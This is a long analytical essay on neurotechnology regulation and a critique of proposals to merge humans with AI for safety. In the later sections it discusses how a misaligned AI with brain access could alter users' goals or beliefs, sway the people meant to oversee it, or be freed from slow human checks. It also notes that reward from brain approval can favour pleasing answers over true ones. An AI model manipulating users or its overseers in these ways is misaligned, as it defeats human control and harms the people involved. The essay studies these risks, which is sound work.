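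The best-known use of the amendment concerned brain data rather than enhancement. Guido Girardi, one of the five senators, bought Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records brain activity. SCJN's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, explains that his free licence did not let him export his own recordings, but Emotiv kept them. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court held that storing the data violated his mental integrity and privacy, and ordered Emotiv to delete it. According to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, the company promised to do so and halted sales in Chile.

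The court also told Chile's health authority to look into the headset. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the authority decided that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and so it fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. The article also mentions critics who think existing privacy law could have justified much of the ruling. If they are right, the case is weak evidence of how Chileans feel about neurotechnology, since a court might also order a shop to delete a customer's records.

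Chile's Senate has passed a bill with detailed rules, but a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it in April 2026, and the law article *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026) also describes it as pending. Chile's new general data protection law may also be delayed. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that in October a Senate committee backed postponing it by a year, to December 2027. A healthy Chilean who wanted a brain implant would therefore find a constitutional principle but no specific rule allowing or prohibiting the implant.

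### Neural data in American law

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024. By mid-2026, Pluribus News counted five such state laws, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, and a bill in Delaware that the governor had not yet signed. Both parties have supported these laws. California's bill passed 38 to 0 in one chamber and 76 to 0 in the other (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*).

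California, Colorado and Connecticut have each added neural data to the types of personal information that an existing privacy law treats as sensitive, but they define it differently. Connecticut's amendment covers information from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), according to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025). It took effect in July 2026. California's law also includes the rest of the nervous system, so it would cover data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm, while Connecticut's would not. Colorado's law includes these other nerves too, but protects the data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* discusses how lawmakers can set a boundary when so many kinds of data might reveal mental activity.

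None of these laws regulates who may have an implant. A Colorado company selling memory implants to healthy people might need their consent before processing their data, but the state's neural data law would not stop the sale. Lawmakers are still arguing over enforcement and the use of neurotechnology at work. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists bills in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue. Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, describes companies, unions and lawmakers in California competing to shape the rules for data from brain sensors.

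The United States has no federal law on neural data. Three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, a year and $10 million to study the subject (Congressional Record, 2025). The White House would then write guidance on which neurotechnologies federal agencies may buy and use, and for what purposes. Under the bill's combined deadlines, agencies might not have to follow that guidance until more than two and a half years after the law passed. Private companies would face no new restrictions unless Congress acted again. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *MIND Act of 2025*.

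The bill asks the FTC to recommend some uses of neural data that should be illegal even if the person consents. Its examples are practices designed to manipulate behaviour or erode mental privacy. It does not mention enhancement as a reason for prohibition.

### From medical approval to healthy users

For a healthy person who wants an implant, medical device rules matter more than neural data laws. In the United States, a product counts as a device if its maker intends it to treat a disease or to affect any function of the body. An implant meant to improve memory would therefore need FDA permission even though it treats no disease.

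For the riskiest devices, which would almost certainly include a brain implant, the FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. This comparison favours patients, who have more to gain than healthy people from the same surgery. The FDA might not count a healthy person's sharper memory as a benefit to health. No rule requires implants to be approved for treatment before enhancement, but the comparison makes that order very likely.

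The FDA approves a device for a stated use, and the company may not advertise it for others. But federal law protects doctors' right to use a legally marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease", whatever the label says. It is doubtful that wanting a better memory counts as a condition. A surgeon who implanted a device in a healthy person would also have to consider malpractice suits, the state medical board and whether any hospital would allow the operation.

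Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to ban a device for one use while leaving it legal for others. It could ban an implant for enhancement but keep it available to patients. To do so, it would have to show deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, and could not base the ban on public revulsion.

A treatment approved for patients can later reach healthy people, as Botox did. The FDA approved it for eye muscle disorders in 1989, doctors began using it on wrinkles, and in 2002 the FDA approved it for frown lines. Brain implants could follow the same route, but much more slowly, because brain surgery is far harder to justify than an injection that wears off in a few months.

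Worn devices face fewer regulatory obstacles than implants. The FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products that claim only to help with things like relaxation or concentration. Implants do not qualify, and the agency's guidance has given a brain stimulator advertised for better memory as an example of a product that is too risky. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that manufacturers must tell the FDA which parts of a learning algorithm may change without new authorisation. A company therefore could not sell a simple implant and later turn its software into a far more capable AI without going back to the agency.

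The European Union regulates some brain devices that have no medical purpose. Its medical device regulation includes a short list of non-medical products, such as coloured contact lenses, skin fillers and equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. In December 2022 the European Commission put the brain stimulators in the highest risk class for safety reasons, including seizures and atypical brain development. Many scientists who work with brain stimulation protested that this was too strict.

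EU law allows the maker of a medical device to justify some risk by its benefit to patients. A product without a medical purpose has no such benefit, so it must carry either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk for its use. A stimulator for healthy people must therefore meet a stricter safety standard than one for patients, but the EU does not forbid people to enhance themselves.

The European list does not cover headsets that only record brain activity. It also seems not to cover a recording-only implant sold to healthy people for playing games. Ordinary product safety law and each country's rules for surgeons would still apply. Lawmakers probably did not expect such an implant when they wrote the list. If they had wanted to keep machines out of healthy brains, they would hardly have regulated a magnetic coil held against the head and left out electrodes inside it. De Castro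 (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Neuroenhanced?*, argues more generally that current rules are poorly suited to enhancement without a therapeutic purpose.

### China's policy

In 2025, seven Chinese government departments published a plan to build a BCI industry with two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The plan includes consumer and industrial uses as well as medicine.

The science ministry's ethics guidelines of February 2024 are more cautious. They say BCI research should mainly aim to restore lost abilities. Researchers may also explore devices that improve the attention, sleep or memory of healthy people, but only to a limited extent, under strict supervision and where the benefit is clear.

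The guidelines are advisory, but separate rules on ethics review are binding. Since December 2023, clinical research that uses invasive BCIs to treat neurological or psychiatric disease has needed a second review by outside experts after the institution's own committee approves it. So has the development of "human-machine integration" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. These are among the few binding rules anywhere that name human-machine integration as a category, and they require extra scrutiny instead of banning it.

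### Laws against compulsory microchips

American states passed laws about implants long before they passed any about neural data. In 2004 the FDA cleared a chip the size of a grain of rice that goes under the skin and carries an identification number. Two years later Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, with a penalty of up to $10,000. California and North Dakota followed in 2007, and about a dozen states now have similar laws, some of which apply only to employers.

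These laws ban compulsory chip implants but allow voluntary ones. In 2017 a Wisconsin company offered its staff chips that opened doors and paid for snacks, and dozens of employees accepted. The state's law allowed this because the chips were optional. In 2019 a Nevada bill proposed to extend that state's ban on compulsory chips to voluntary programmes, which is much harder to explain by a concern for consent.

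Most of these laws were written for identification chips, so it is uncertain how many would cover a brain implant. California's definition includes anything that can transmit personal information, as a wireless BCI could, so an employer there who ordered staff to get one would probably break the law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. In November, the magazine Reason criticised the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, reporting that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI.

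The bill's reported provisions cover AI systems, not implants or the people who have them. A speech implant with a modest decoding program would probably be unaffected unless the bill defines advanced AI very broadly. But the bill would make a superintelligent system itself illegal, presumably even if it were connected to a willing person's brain. The bill could therefore prevent the most ambitious forms of human-AI integration without regulating human bodies or minds.

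### Whether privacy stands in for unease

Lawmakers may feel uneasy about joining people to machines, or hear from voters who do, and turn that unease into rules on privacy and consent because such rules are easier to defend in court. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a law against gay sex and rejected the argument that a majority's moral disapproval is enough to make something a crime. Lawmakers may instead write these rules because they care about privacy and consent.

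The microchip laws provide the best evidence of unease being translated into rules about consent. In 2010 Mark Cole, a Republican in Virginia's House of Delegates, sponsored a bill against compulsory implants. He told reporters that some people thought the chips might be the biblical mark that everyone will need to buy or sell in the end times. The bill itself was about consent, though Cole also said he was worried about privacy. It did not become law.

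The Chilean debate also contains a good deal of unease. Girardi spoke repeatedly about transhumanism, and a university rector told the committee that people are not entitled to do everything technology makes possible. But they said this openly, in an official record, and the senators centred their legal argument on human dignity. People using privacy arguments to hide their discomfort would probably have been more discreet. Girardi also said he wanted to encourage neurotechnology as long as it served people. His main fears were inequality and the loss of free will, which are different from disgust.

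A real concern for privacy explains the American data laws better than disgust does. They cover the headbands that people can already buy, which hardly anyone finds repellent. The MIND Act also addresses data on heart rate and eye movements. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asking what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today. The MIND Act's sponsors gave similar reasons in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*. These statements can't establish the lawmakers' motives, since a lawmaker with other motives would say much the same. But the laws don't restrict brain chips for healthy people, the product that made most Americans uneasy in Pew's surveys.

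Legislators who want to ban such a product can do so even if none exists yet. Dozens of countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person.

Organised advocacy may explain the content of these laws better than public feeling. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, recommends a general approach to states considering such laws, and Collins presented that approach to Vermont's legislature. This would help explain why the laws resemble one another. LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam* suggests that support from both parties could also help the laws pass faster. Legislators can vote for brain privacy without having a view on whether people should merge with machines.

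Overall, public aversion to enhancement has had little visible effect on these rules. The effect is clearest in the microchip laws, and perhaps in UNESCO's references to dignity and identity. The data and device rules can be explained without it.

Better evidence would come from early drafts and private correspondence. If legislators had first proposed to ban enhancement and switched to privacy after their lawyers objected, that would be strong evidence that they had translated an objection to enhancement into one about privacy. Researchers could also ask legislators about an imaginary implant that is safe, affordable and voluntary, and never sends data outside the skull. Those who care mainly about privacy and consent should have little reason to restrict it. If most still wanted to, they would have some other reason, and the researchers would need to ask whether it was unnaturalness, fear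 of losing control or doubt that such an implant could exist.

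## The proposal to merge with AI as a safety strategy

Lawmakers have mostly treated enhancement as something people may want, and asked how to keep it safe and voluntary. Some prominent figures in the AI industry think one form of enhancement, merging with AI, may be necessary. They expect AI to become far more intelligent than people, and think humans would be safer merging with it than trying to control it from outside.

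### What proponents have said

Elon Musk stated the idea in September 2016, when Sam Altman, his co-founder at OpenAI, asked him what a good future with AI would look like (Altman, 2016, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). Musk answered that people already have a digital extension of themselves in their phones and computers but exchange information with it far too slowly, and that a fast link to the brain would let them merge with AI. He said this would also solve the control problem (keeping advanced AI under human control) if everyone who wanted the link could have it, because "we are the AI, collectively". He described this as a hopeful prediction, not something he was advocating.

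In that interview Musk mainly feared that a company or a dictator would gain sole control of powerful AI. He was less concerned that AI would start acting on its own. By the following year he was giving a second reason for merging with AI. He told the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, that the more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. With enough bandwidth (the rate at which a channel carries information), the AI would feel like part of its user. Someone whose AI had solved a problem would think "I got it", just as people say they are hungry, not that their limbic system is. Urban admits that he could never hold on to this idea for long and kept picturing a voice in his head instead.

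Musk was sometimes more tentative. According to HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wants Humans To Embrace Cybernetic Borg Implants*, he told the World Government Summit that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem". When Urban objected that computers would still think much faster than people, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve everything but called it a step in the right direction.

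Altman published his own version, *The Merge*, in 2017, calling merging "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He defined merging very broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought the process had already begun with smartphones and social media.

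The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been predicting a merger for longer than either of them. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects tiny devices to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. These predictions are mainly about ability. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, comes closer to a safety argument. It claims that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without technologies such as a faster fusion of humans and machines.

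### What the companies are building

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain interface company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* cites a Bloomberg report that the company raised $252 million in all. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which should be less invasive than electrodes and reach more nerve cells.

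Ultrasound's advantage over electrodes is that it covers much more of the brain. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another ultrasound company, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound can map blood flow throughout it. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond when nerve cells fire, so ultrasound tracks brain activity more slowly.

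OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and says that BCIs will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI. These are claims about ability and convenience. The announcement also promises that the interfaces will be safe, but this seems to mean safe for the brain. It does not claim that they would make AI systems share human goals, which was the reason Altman gave in 2017 for merging.

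Musk's recent statements about Neuralink have also mostly been about abilities. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports that in June he spoke of restoring speech, sight and walking, and of later providing "superhuman cybernetic abilities". In 2017 he told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in about eight to ten years, or about 2025 to 2027. As of late 2026, Neuralink is still testing its implant on patients.

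Journalists sometimes describe existing brain implants as an early form of merging with AI. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for *Life* of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg and describes AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh can move a cursor by thought, which has given him back a good deal of independence. But the software does not supply him with thoughts, and he can use a chatbot only as everyone else does, by sending it messages.

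Kurzweil joined a third company, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), Subsense is developing an interface that would have users snort nanoparticles instead of undergoing surgery.

All of these products could work as intended without making AI any safer. A device that lets people type by thinking would be useful whether or not the AI it connected to was trustworthy.

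### Enhancing researchers, merging, and training AI on brain data

Brain interfaces might reduce the danger from AI in three different ways, which people often confuse. One is enhancement. An implant that made alignment researchers think better or collaborate more closely might help them find out sooner how to make AI safe. The AI would remain separate from the researchers, who would work on it as they do now.

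Merging, by contrast, is supposed to make people safe by removing the separation.

The third idea is to use recordings of brain activity to train AI. Developers already train AI systems on human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better. Each choice conveys very little information. If the person were wearing a brain-recording device, the AI might also learn that one answer seemed funny but slightly cruel, or that the person hesitated. Developers could also train a model to predict both a sentence and the brain activity that accompanied it, in the hope that the model would reason more as people do. Both methods need a device that can read from the brain, but not write to it, and existing cap-like devices might be good enough for early experiments.

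Somebody would first have to work out which brain signals correspond to which feelings, and that could be hard. Brain data also may not be much better than cheaper measures such as detailed ratings, facial expressions or pupil size. An AI trained to produce approval in the brain might also learn to give pleasing answers instead of true ones, which is already a problem with ordinary ratings.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports how 16 researchers and specialists compared six approaches of this kind. They expected the approaches with the greatest potential benefit to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The exception was "cyborgism", which interleaves human thinking with AI output and so comes closest to merging. They expected it to be slow and difficult too, but to do little for alignment even if it succeeded. The rankings came from small groups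 in a two-hour meeting, so they are only a rough guide to specialists' views, but the participants were interested enough in neurotechnology to attend.

### The argument for merging

Neither Musk nor Altman has set out the argument step by step, but their statements suggest something like this:

1. AI will become far more capable than people, and nobody will stop its development.
2. An AI that is separate from people may pursue goals that conflict with theirs, or may serve a few people against the rest.
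3. A fast enough connection would make the AI part of its user's mind, so that it pursued the user's goals.
4. People joined to AI could keep up with AI systems that have no human part.
5. Enough people would join, and soon enough, to stop any person or machine from dominating the others.

Many people who worry about AI accept the second premise and reject part of the first. Geoffrey Hinton and the others who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 evidently thought that governments could stop its development at least temporarily. Musk told Urban in 2015 that people should not build superintelligence, and turned to other plans after concluding that his warnings had no effect. The last three premises are specific to merging.

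### Whether connection would give an AI its user's goals

Musk supports the third premise with an analogy. He divides the brain into the cortex, which thinks, and the limbic system, which is primitive and instinctive. He says the two generally work well together and that he has never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He expects an AI layer to fit in with them in the same way.

This picture of the brain is simplified, but the analogy still has merit. Hunger and fear are crude compared with the ability to plan, yet people devote much of their planning to getting food and staying safe. A simple system can therefore steer a far more capable one, as humans would need to do with AI.

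Fast communication does not explain why the parts of the brain work well together. They evolved together, in bodies that survived or died as a whole, and from birth the cortex learns partly from feelings of pleasure and pain that older structures help to produce. A company would train an AI separately, for its own purposes, and then attach it to an adult. A faster link would give the AI better information about what its user wanted, but would not by itself make it act in the user's interest. Fraudsters, for example, use their knowledge of what people want to exploit them.

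A defender of merging could reply that the AI might learn from its user's brain from the start, as the cortex does. That might work, but then the training would align the AI, and the link would matter because it supplied the data. This amounts to training AI on brain data, which doesn't require anyone to experience the AI as part of themselves.

Altman's essay contains some evidence against his own conclusion. He complains that phones tell people what to do and that social media feeds determine how they feel, and says he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If this is already a kind of merge, the machine still serves the goals its creators gave it, despite a close and constant connection with its users. His point about two species in conflict doesn't help his case much either, because humans are a single species and still fight wars over things that only one side can have.

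If an AI's output felt like a person's own thought, that would not show that the AI shared the person's goals. Urban describes several levels of access to information, which he worked out with the writer Ramez Naam. At the lowest, a person wonders about a fact and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At the next, the person knows the answer a moment later. At a still higher level, the person cannot tell whether the fact came from the cloud or from memory. People at the lowest level would know where an answer came from and could distrust it. At the level where people cannot tell the source, they would lose that protection, though that level best fits what Musk means by merging.

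### Whether the AI must be aligned already

Merging requires a device that both reads from the brain and writes to it. A device that only reads could expose private thoughts or misinterpret them, but it could not directly change what its user wants. An AI that can stimulate the brain could change its user's goals to match its own. The two would then share goals, as the third premise requires, but the AI would control the human.

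Urban also warns that a hacker with access to brain interfaces might change people's votes or beliefs without their noticing, which he calls the scariest part of his article. A misaligned AI would be in a better position to do this than a hacker, because its user would have given it access.

The main objection to merging as a safety measure is that it does not make the AI safe. Nobody should let an unaligned AI write to a brain, and people are already safe from an aligned one without the operation.

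*Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* explored this risk using a language model in place of a brain. A second system read the model's internal activity and pushed it in chosen directions. Pushes suited to the task improved the model's performance, but unsuitable ones reduced it by more. A language model is a poor substitute for a brain, and a system that already performs well usually has more room to get worse than to improve. That would also be true of a healthy brain, so the result is at least a reason for caution about stimulating one.

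Defenders of merging could reply that alignment is a matter of degree. A modest AI might be safe enough to connect to people, who could then use their new abilities to keep the next, more capable AI in check, and so on. This would avoid the dilemma if each generation of users could reliably tell whether the next AI was safe. But merging would then be a way of enhancing the people who do the checking, and the strategy would fail if the AI had subtly influenced their judgement.

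They could also limit the hardware, so that the device could stimulate only certain areas at a low strength and the user could always switch it off. Such limits make sense for any implant, but they would leave the AI able to send only a few simple signals, which would make it closer to an external device than to a part of the mind.

The third reply is the most convincing. Even a perfectly aligned AI serves somebody, and Musk's original fear was that it would serve a dictator. After researchers had solved alignment, spreading AI widely might protect people from each other. But this supports giving everyone access to good AI, which a phone could provide. An implant would add something only if people with phones could not keep up.

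### Whether hybrids would keep their human part

Musk told Urban that an AI that has to wait for slow humans will "just go by itself". The same pressure to bypass humans would exist inside a human-AI hybrid. Suppose an AI completes a project in 1,000 steps of one second each, and its human part spends ten seconds checking every tenth step. The AI's work and the checks each take 1,000 seconds. If a new version of the AI is ten times faster, its work takes 100 seconds, but the checks still take 1,000. Dropping the checks would then make the hybrid eleven times as fast. A better link between the human and the AI might reduce the time needed to communicate a decision, but the human spends most of the ten seconds making it.

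Competing companies, armies and individuals would therefore be tempted to consult the human part less often each time the AI improved. Similarly, in chess, a person working with a program could beat a program alone for some years after computers overtook the best players. Programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

Human checks would continue if they prevented mistakes serious enough to justify the delay, or if the law required them. Both are realistic, and regulators require slow human checks in medicine and aviation. But such a law could equally require checks by people without implants, so it would not make merging more necessary.

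In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the machine portion of human intelligence would keep growing until it predominated, while the biological portion stayed about the same. He welcomes this because he regards the result as still human. But the safety argument relies on the biological portion as the source of the hybrid's goals. If that portion ends up with no real influence over what the hybrid does, the hybrid is no safer than a separate AI.

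### How fast people can communicate

Musk's case relies heavily on bandwidth. At the summit he said that computers can exchange a trillion bits per second, while people typing on their phones manage ten. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, agree with Musk's figure for typing but don't think the fingers set the limit. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second if a word has five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Slight differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

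They then looked for tasks that would show whether people think faster than their fingers can move. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In a recent record, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. The table gives this and other rates, most of them from Zheng and Meister.

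| Activity or device | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube (record) | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Pointing with a worn BCI | 0.3–0.5 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 5 |

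The two pointing rates come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which tested a commercial device. Information is measured differently for pointing than for language, so these two rates are only roughly comparable with the others. The speech implant's rate is calculated from its speed of 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed.

The figures suggest that better implants could let paralysed people communicate at the speed of ordinary speech, perhaps three to eight times as fast as with the 2023 implant. The gain for healthy people who can already talk is much less obvious. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second however many electrodes he had, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the research, says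 in Scientific American that neural engineering may never get round this limit on conscious thought.

### Objections to the estimate

The figure of ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Listening is estimated at 13 bits per second and speaking at 39, although people can listen about as fast as others speak, so the counting method alone can change the estimate threefold.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465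 bits per second if each of 14 major joints can take ten positions and the positions change ten times a second. Angle writes for Paradromics, which promotes high-bandwidth implants, and his figure is probably too high because it treats every joint as moving independently, when most combinations of positions never occur. But he is surely right that controlling a body takes more information than choosing what to do with it.

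Angle also argues that people want more than speed from an interface. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision conveys one bit of information. A paralysed player could take part by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it has no bearing on whether an implant would let people control a superintelligent AI.

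The objection most favourable to Musk is that nobody has measured thought directly. All the estimates come from tasks people perform with their ordinary senses and bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, and calls its size an open question. He doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude, because the brain evolved to control a body and its rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals with very different brain sizes.

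### What a wider channel would change

Musk's comparison of a trillion bits with ten sets raw data against what a person chose to say. Measured by raw data, brain implants are already fast. The 1,024 electrodes in a Neuralink implant produce roughly 200 million bits per second, while the user's intended output is the movement of a cursor.

A fairer comparison would apply the typist's measure to the AI. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters per token, produces about 400 bits per second, or 40 times as much as the typist. A company can also run a thousand copies at once, which together produce 400,000 bits per second. A person reading at 45 bits per second could follow about 1/9,000 of that output. Even if an implant increased the person's intake tenfold, which is far more than the evidence supports, they could follow only about 1/900. They would still have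 to rely on the AI to summarise the rest, and could trust the summary only if the AI was honest.

More bandwidth might also do little to help people instruct an AI. Telling an AI to stop takes only one bit, but knowing when to do so is difficult, and a wider channel doesn't supply that knowledge. Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eyes already take in information very quickly and that making sense of it is the slow part.

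Jiang identifies another limit on output. A sensitive implant could detect many things a person has not decided to express, such as a word they thought of and rejected or a movement they prepared and then cancelled. An AI that acts on these signals at once will sometimes act on impulses its user would have suppressed, but waiting for the user to confirm them slows communication to the speed at which people decide. An AI that predicts well could reduce the number of confirmations, as autocomplete does, but the user would then leave more decisions to it.

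Writing to the brain has limits too. Jiang doubts that stimulation could install a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's own hands, muscles and hearing, and has to adapt to them through practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts. Writing these would do more for merging than any increase in output, but it would also be the most dangerous kind of access to give a possibly misaligned AI.

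A wider channel would still help patients speak and move more naturally. It would also give researchers better data for training AI, because unspoken reactions, though they make poor commands, may contain information about what people value. Half an hour of typing at ten bits per second yields only 18,000 bits, or about two kilobytes, so even a little usable information from the brain could be a large addition.

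### How many users each idea needs

Musk told Urban that he hoped billions of people would merge with AI and make decisions about the future together. His argument from the balance of power makes sense only at roughly that scale. If only a few thousand people merged and gained great power from it, they would be the small controlling group he set out to prevent.

Even mass uptake might not keep people safe. Urban describes the AI as running in the cloud, so whoever maintained and updated it could influence every user at once. A billion people with the same company's implant would therefore not have independent AIs. And a balance of power protects people only where defence is about as easy as attack. If one user could design a deadly virus with the help of AI, being equally clever might not protect the potential victims.

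Enhancing alignment researchers could succeed with only a few dozen volunteers, and no one else would have to be enhanced. The surgery would have to improve their thinking a good deal to justify its risk, and no existing implant does this for healthy people. It would also have to help alignment more than it helped the development of more powerful AI, which is hard to ensure because the same people and companies often work on both.

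Training AI on brain data might need only a few hundred people, who could wear the devices for an hour at a time. The AI would then learn from the reactions of volunteers, who might not be typical. One proposal in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* would avoid this by measuring the well-being of people across the world and training AI to promote it. That would also require mass uptake, though of devices that only read from the brain.

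## Whether merging with AI could gain public legitimacy

Even if a device could safely join a healthy person's brain to an AI that shared the person's goals, a government that wanted to rely on merging for safety would still need the public to agree. What it would have to ask of people would depend on how many of them had to merge.

### Three versions of the plan

In the first version nearly everyone merges, as Musk's argument about the balance of power requires. Each person would have to consent to a change in their own brain. A majority could vote to legalize and fund the devices, but it could not consent for the people it outvoted. Children can't give informed consent, and UNESCO's Recommendation already opposes enhancing healthy ones. Roughly a fifth of Americans are under 18, so even if every adult merged, only about 80% of the population would have done so.

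People who refused to merge could reasonably demand to keep their jobs, their votes and their access to public services. A government that met these demands would remove much of the pressure to merge, so fewer people would do it. Aversion could then leave too few merged people to keep anyone else's power in check, which would defeat this version.

In the second version, a small group merges and oversees AI for everyone else. Volunteers would be fairly easy to find, but the rest of the public would have to accept the group's authority, as would people in other countries whom the AI could harm. Citizens already give great power to judges and central bankers whose work few of them could check. They could reasonably ask for fixed terms, a say in choosing the overseers, and a panel of unmerged people who could dismiss an overseer and switch off that person's device.

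The demand for a panel exposes a weakness in the plan. Unmerged people can use their power to dismiss an overseer well only if they can tell when the overseer has gone wrong, and if they can tell that, they may be able to oversee the AI themselves.

Aversion to merging with AI would not deter the volunteers, but it might keep other people from trusting them. Castelo and colleagues found that people likened users of powerful enhancement products to robots. Voters who saw the merged overseers that way might reject their authority, even if the overseers did their job well.

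In the third version, adults may merge if they want to. Legislators would have to permit it, and people who dislike the idea would have to tolerate it in others. In return, those people could demand that employers, schools and insurers never require a device, and that public services remain usable without one. Aversion would slow the spread of merging but would not necessarily stop it. Optional merging is the easiest version to justify, but it may do little for safety. If only the most eager tenth of the population merged, they might become the powerful minority that Musk feared.

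### How many people could be persuaded

About 45% of Scott and colleagues' American respondents were absolutists about GM food. Nobody has measured the equivalent for merging, but suppose, for illustration, that 45% of people would refuse to merge whatever the evidence. Proof that merging was beneficial could then persuade at most 55%. If it persuaded half of that 55%, 27.5% of people would merge, which is not far above the 20% who wanted a brain chip in Pew's 2021 survey.

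The assumption that these people would never change their minds is probably too strong. In the 2019 slides on GM food, up to 31% of absolutists changed their minds after hearing a reply to their moral objection. If 31% of the 45% did the same here, the ceiling would rise from 55% to about 69%. Royzman's group found almost no absolutists after clarifying the question, which suggests the ceiling could be even higher.

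Whether this would make universal merging feasible depends on how many people must merge, and Musk has said only that he hopes billions will. If the plan needed 60% of the population, a ceiling of 55% would rule it out but a ceiling of 69% would not. If it needed 80%, either ceiling would rule it out.

Even the higher ceiling is probably too high for merging, because the GM studies asked about a ban. A person who no longer wants to prohibit GM food may still not buy it, and a person who no longer wants to prohibit brain implants may be even less likely to get one. Answering moral objections would therefore help optional merging more than universal merging, since optional merging only requires people to tolerate others doing it.

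### The conditions that helped IVF

IVF may have won acceptance partly because the children were healthy, the patients were sympathetic, the regulator was trusted, there was a visible limit, and people were free to abstain. Merging with AI would have difficulty meeting most of these conditions.

IVF produced visible evidence that it worked within nine months, when a healthy baby was born. Merging for safety would have to prevent a disaster, and a year without one would not show that merging had helped. Satisfied users would not show that merging had worked either, because an AI that had changed what its users wanted might also leave them satisfied.

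Sympathy for patients already helps implants that restore speech or movement win public acceptance. That sympathy would be hard to extend to merging, because its users would mostly be healthy. Sattler and Pietralla's participants found devices far less acceptable for enhancement than for treatment.

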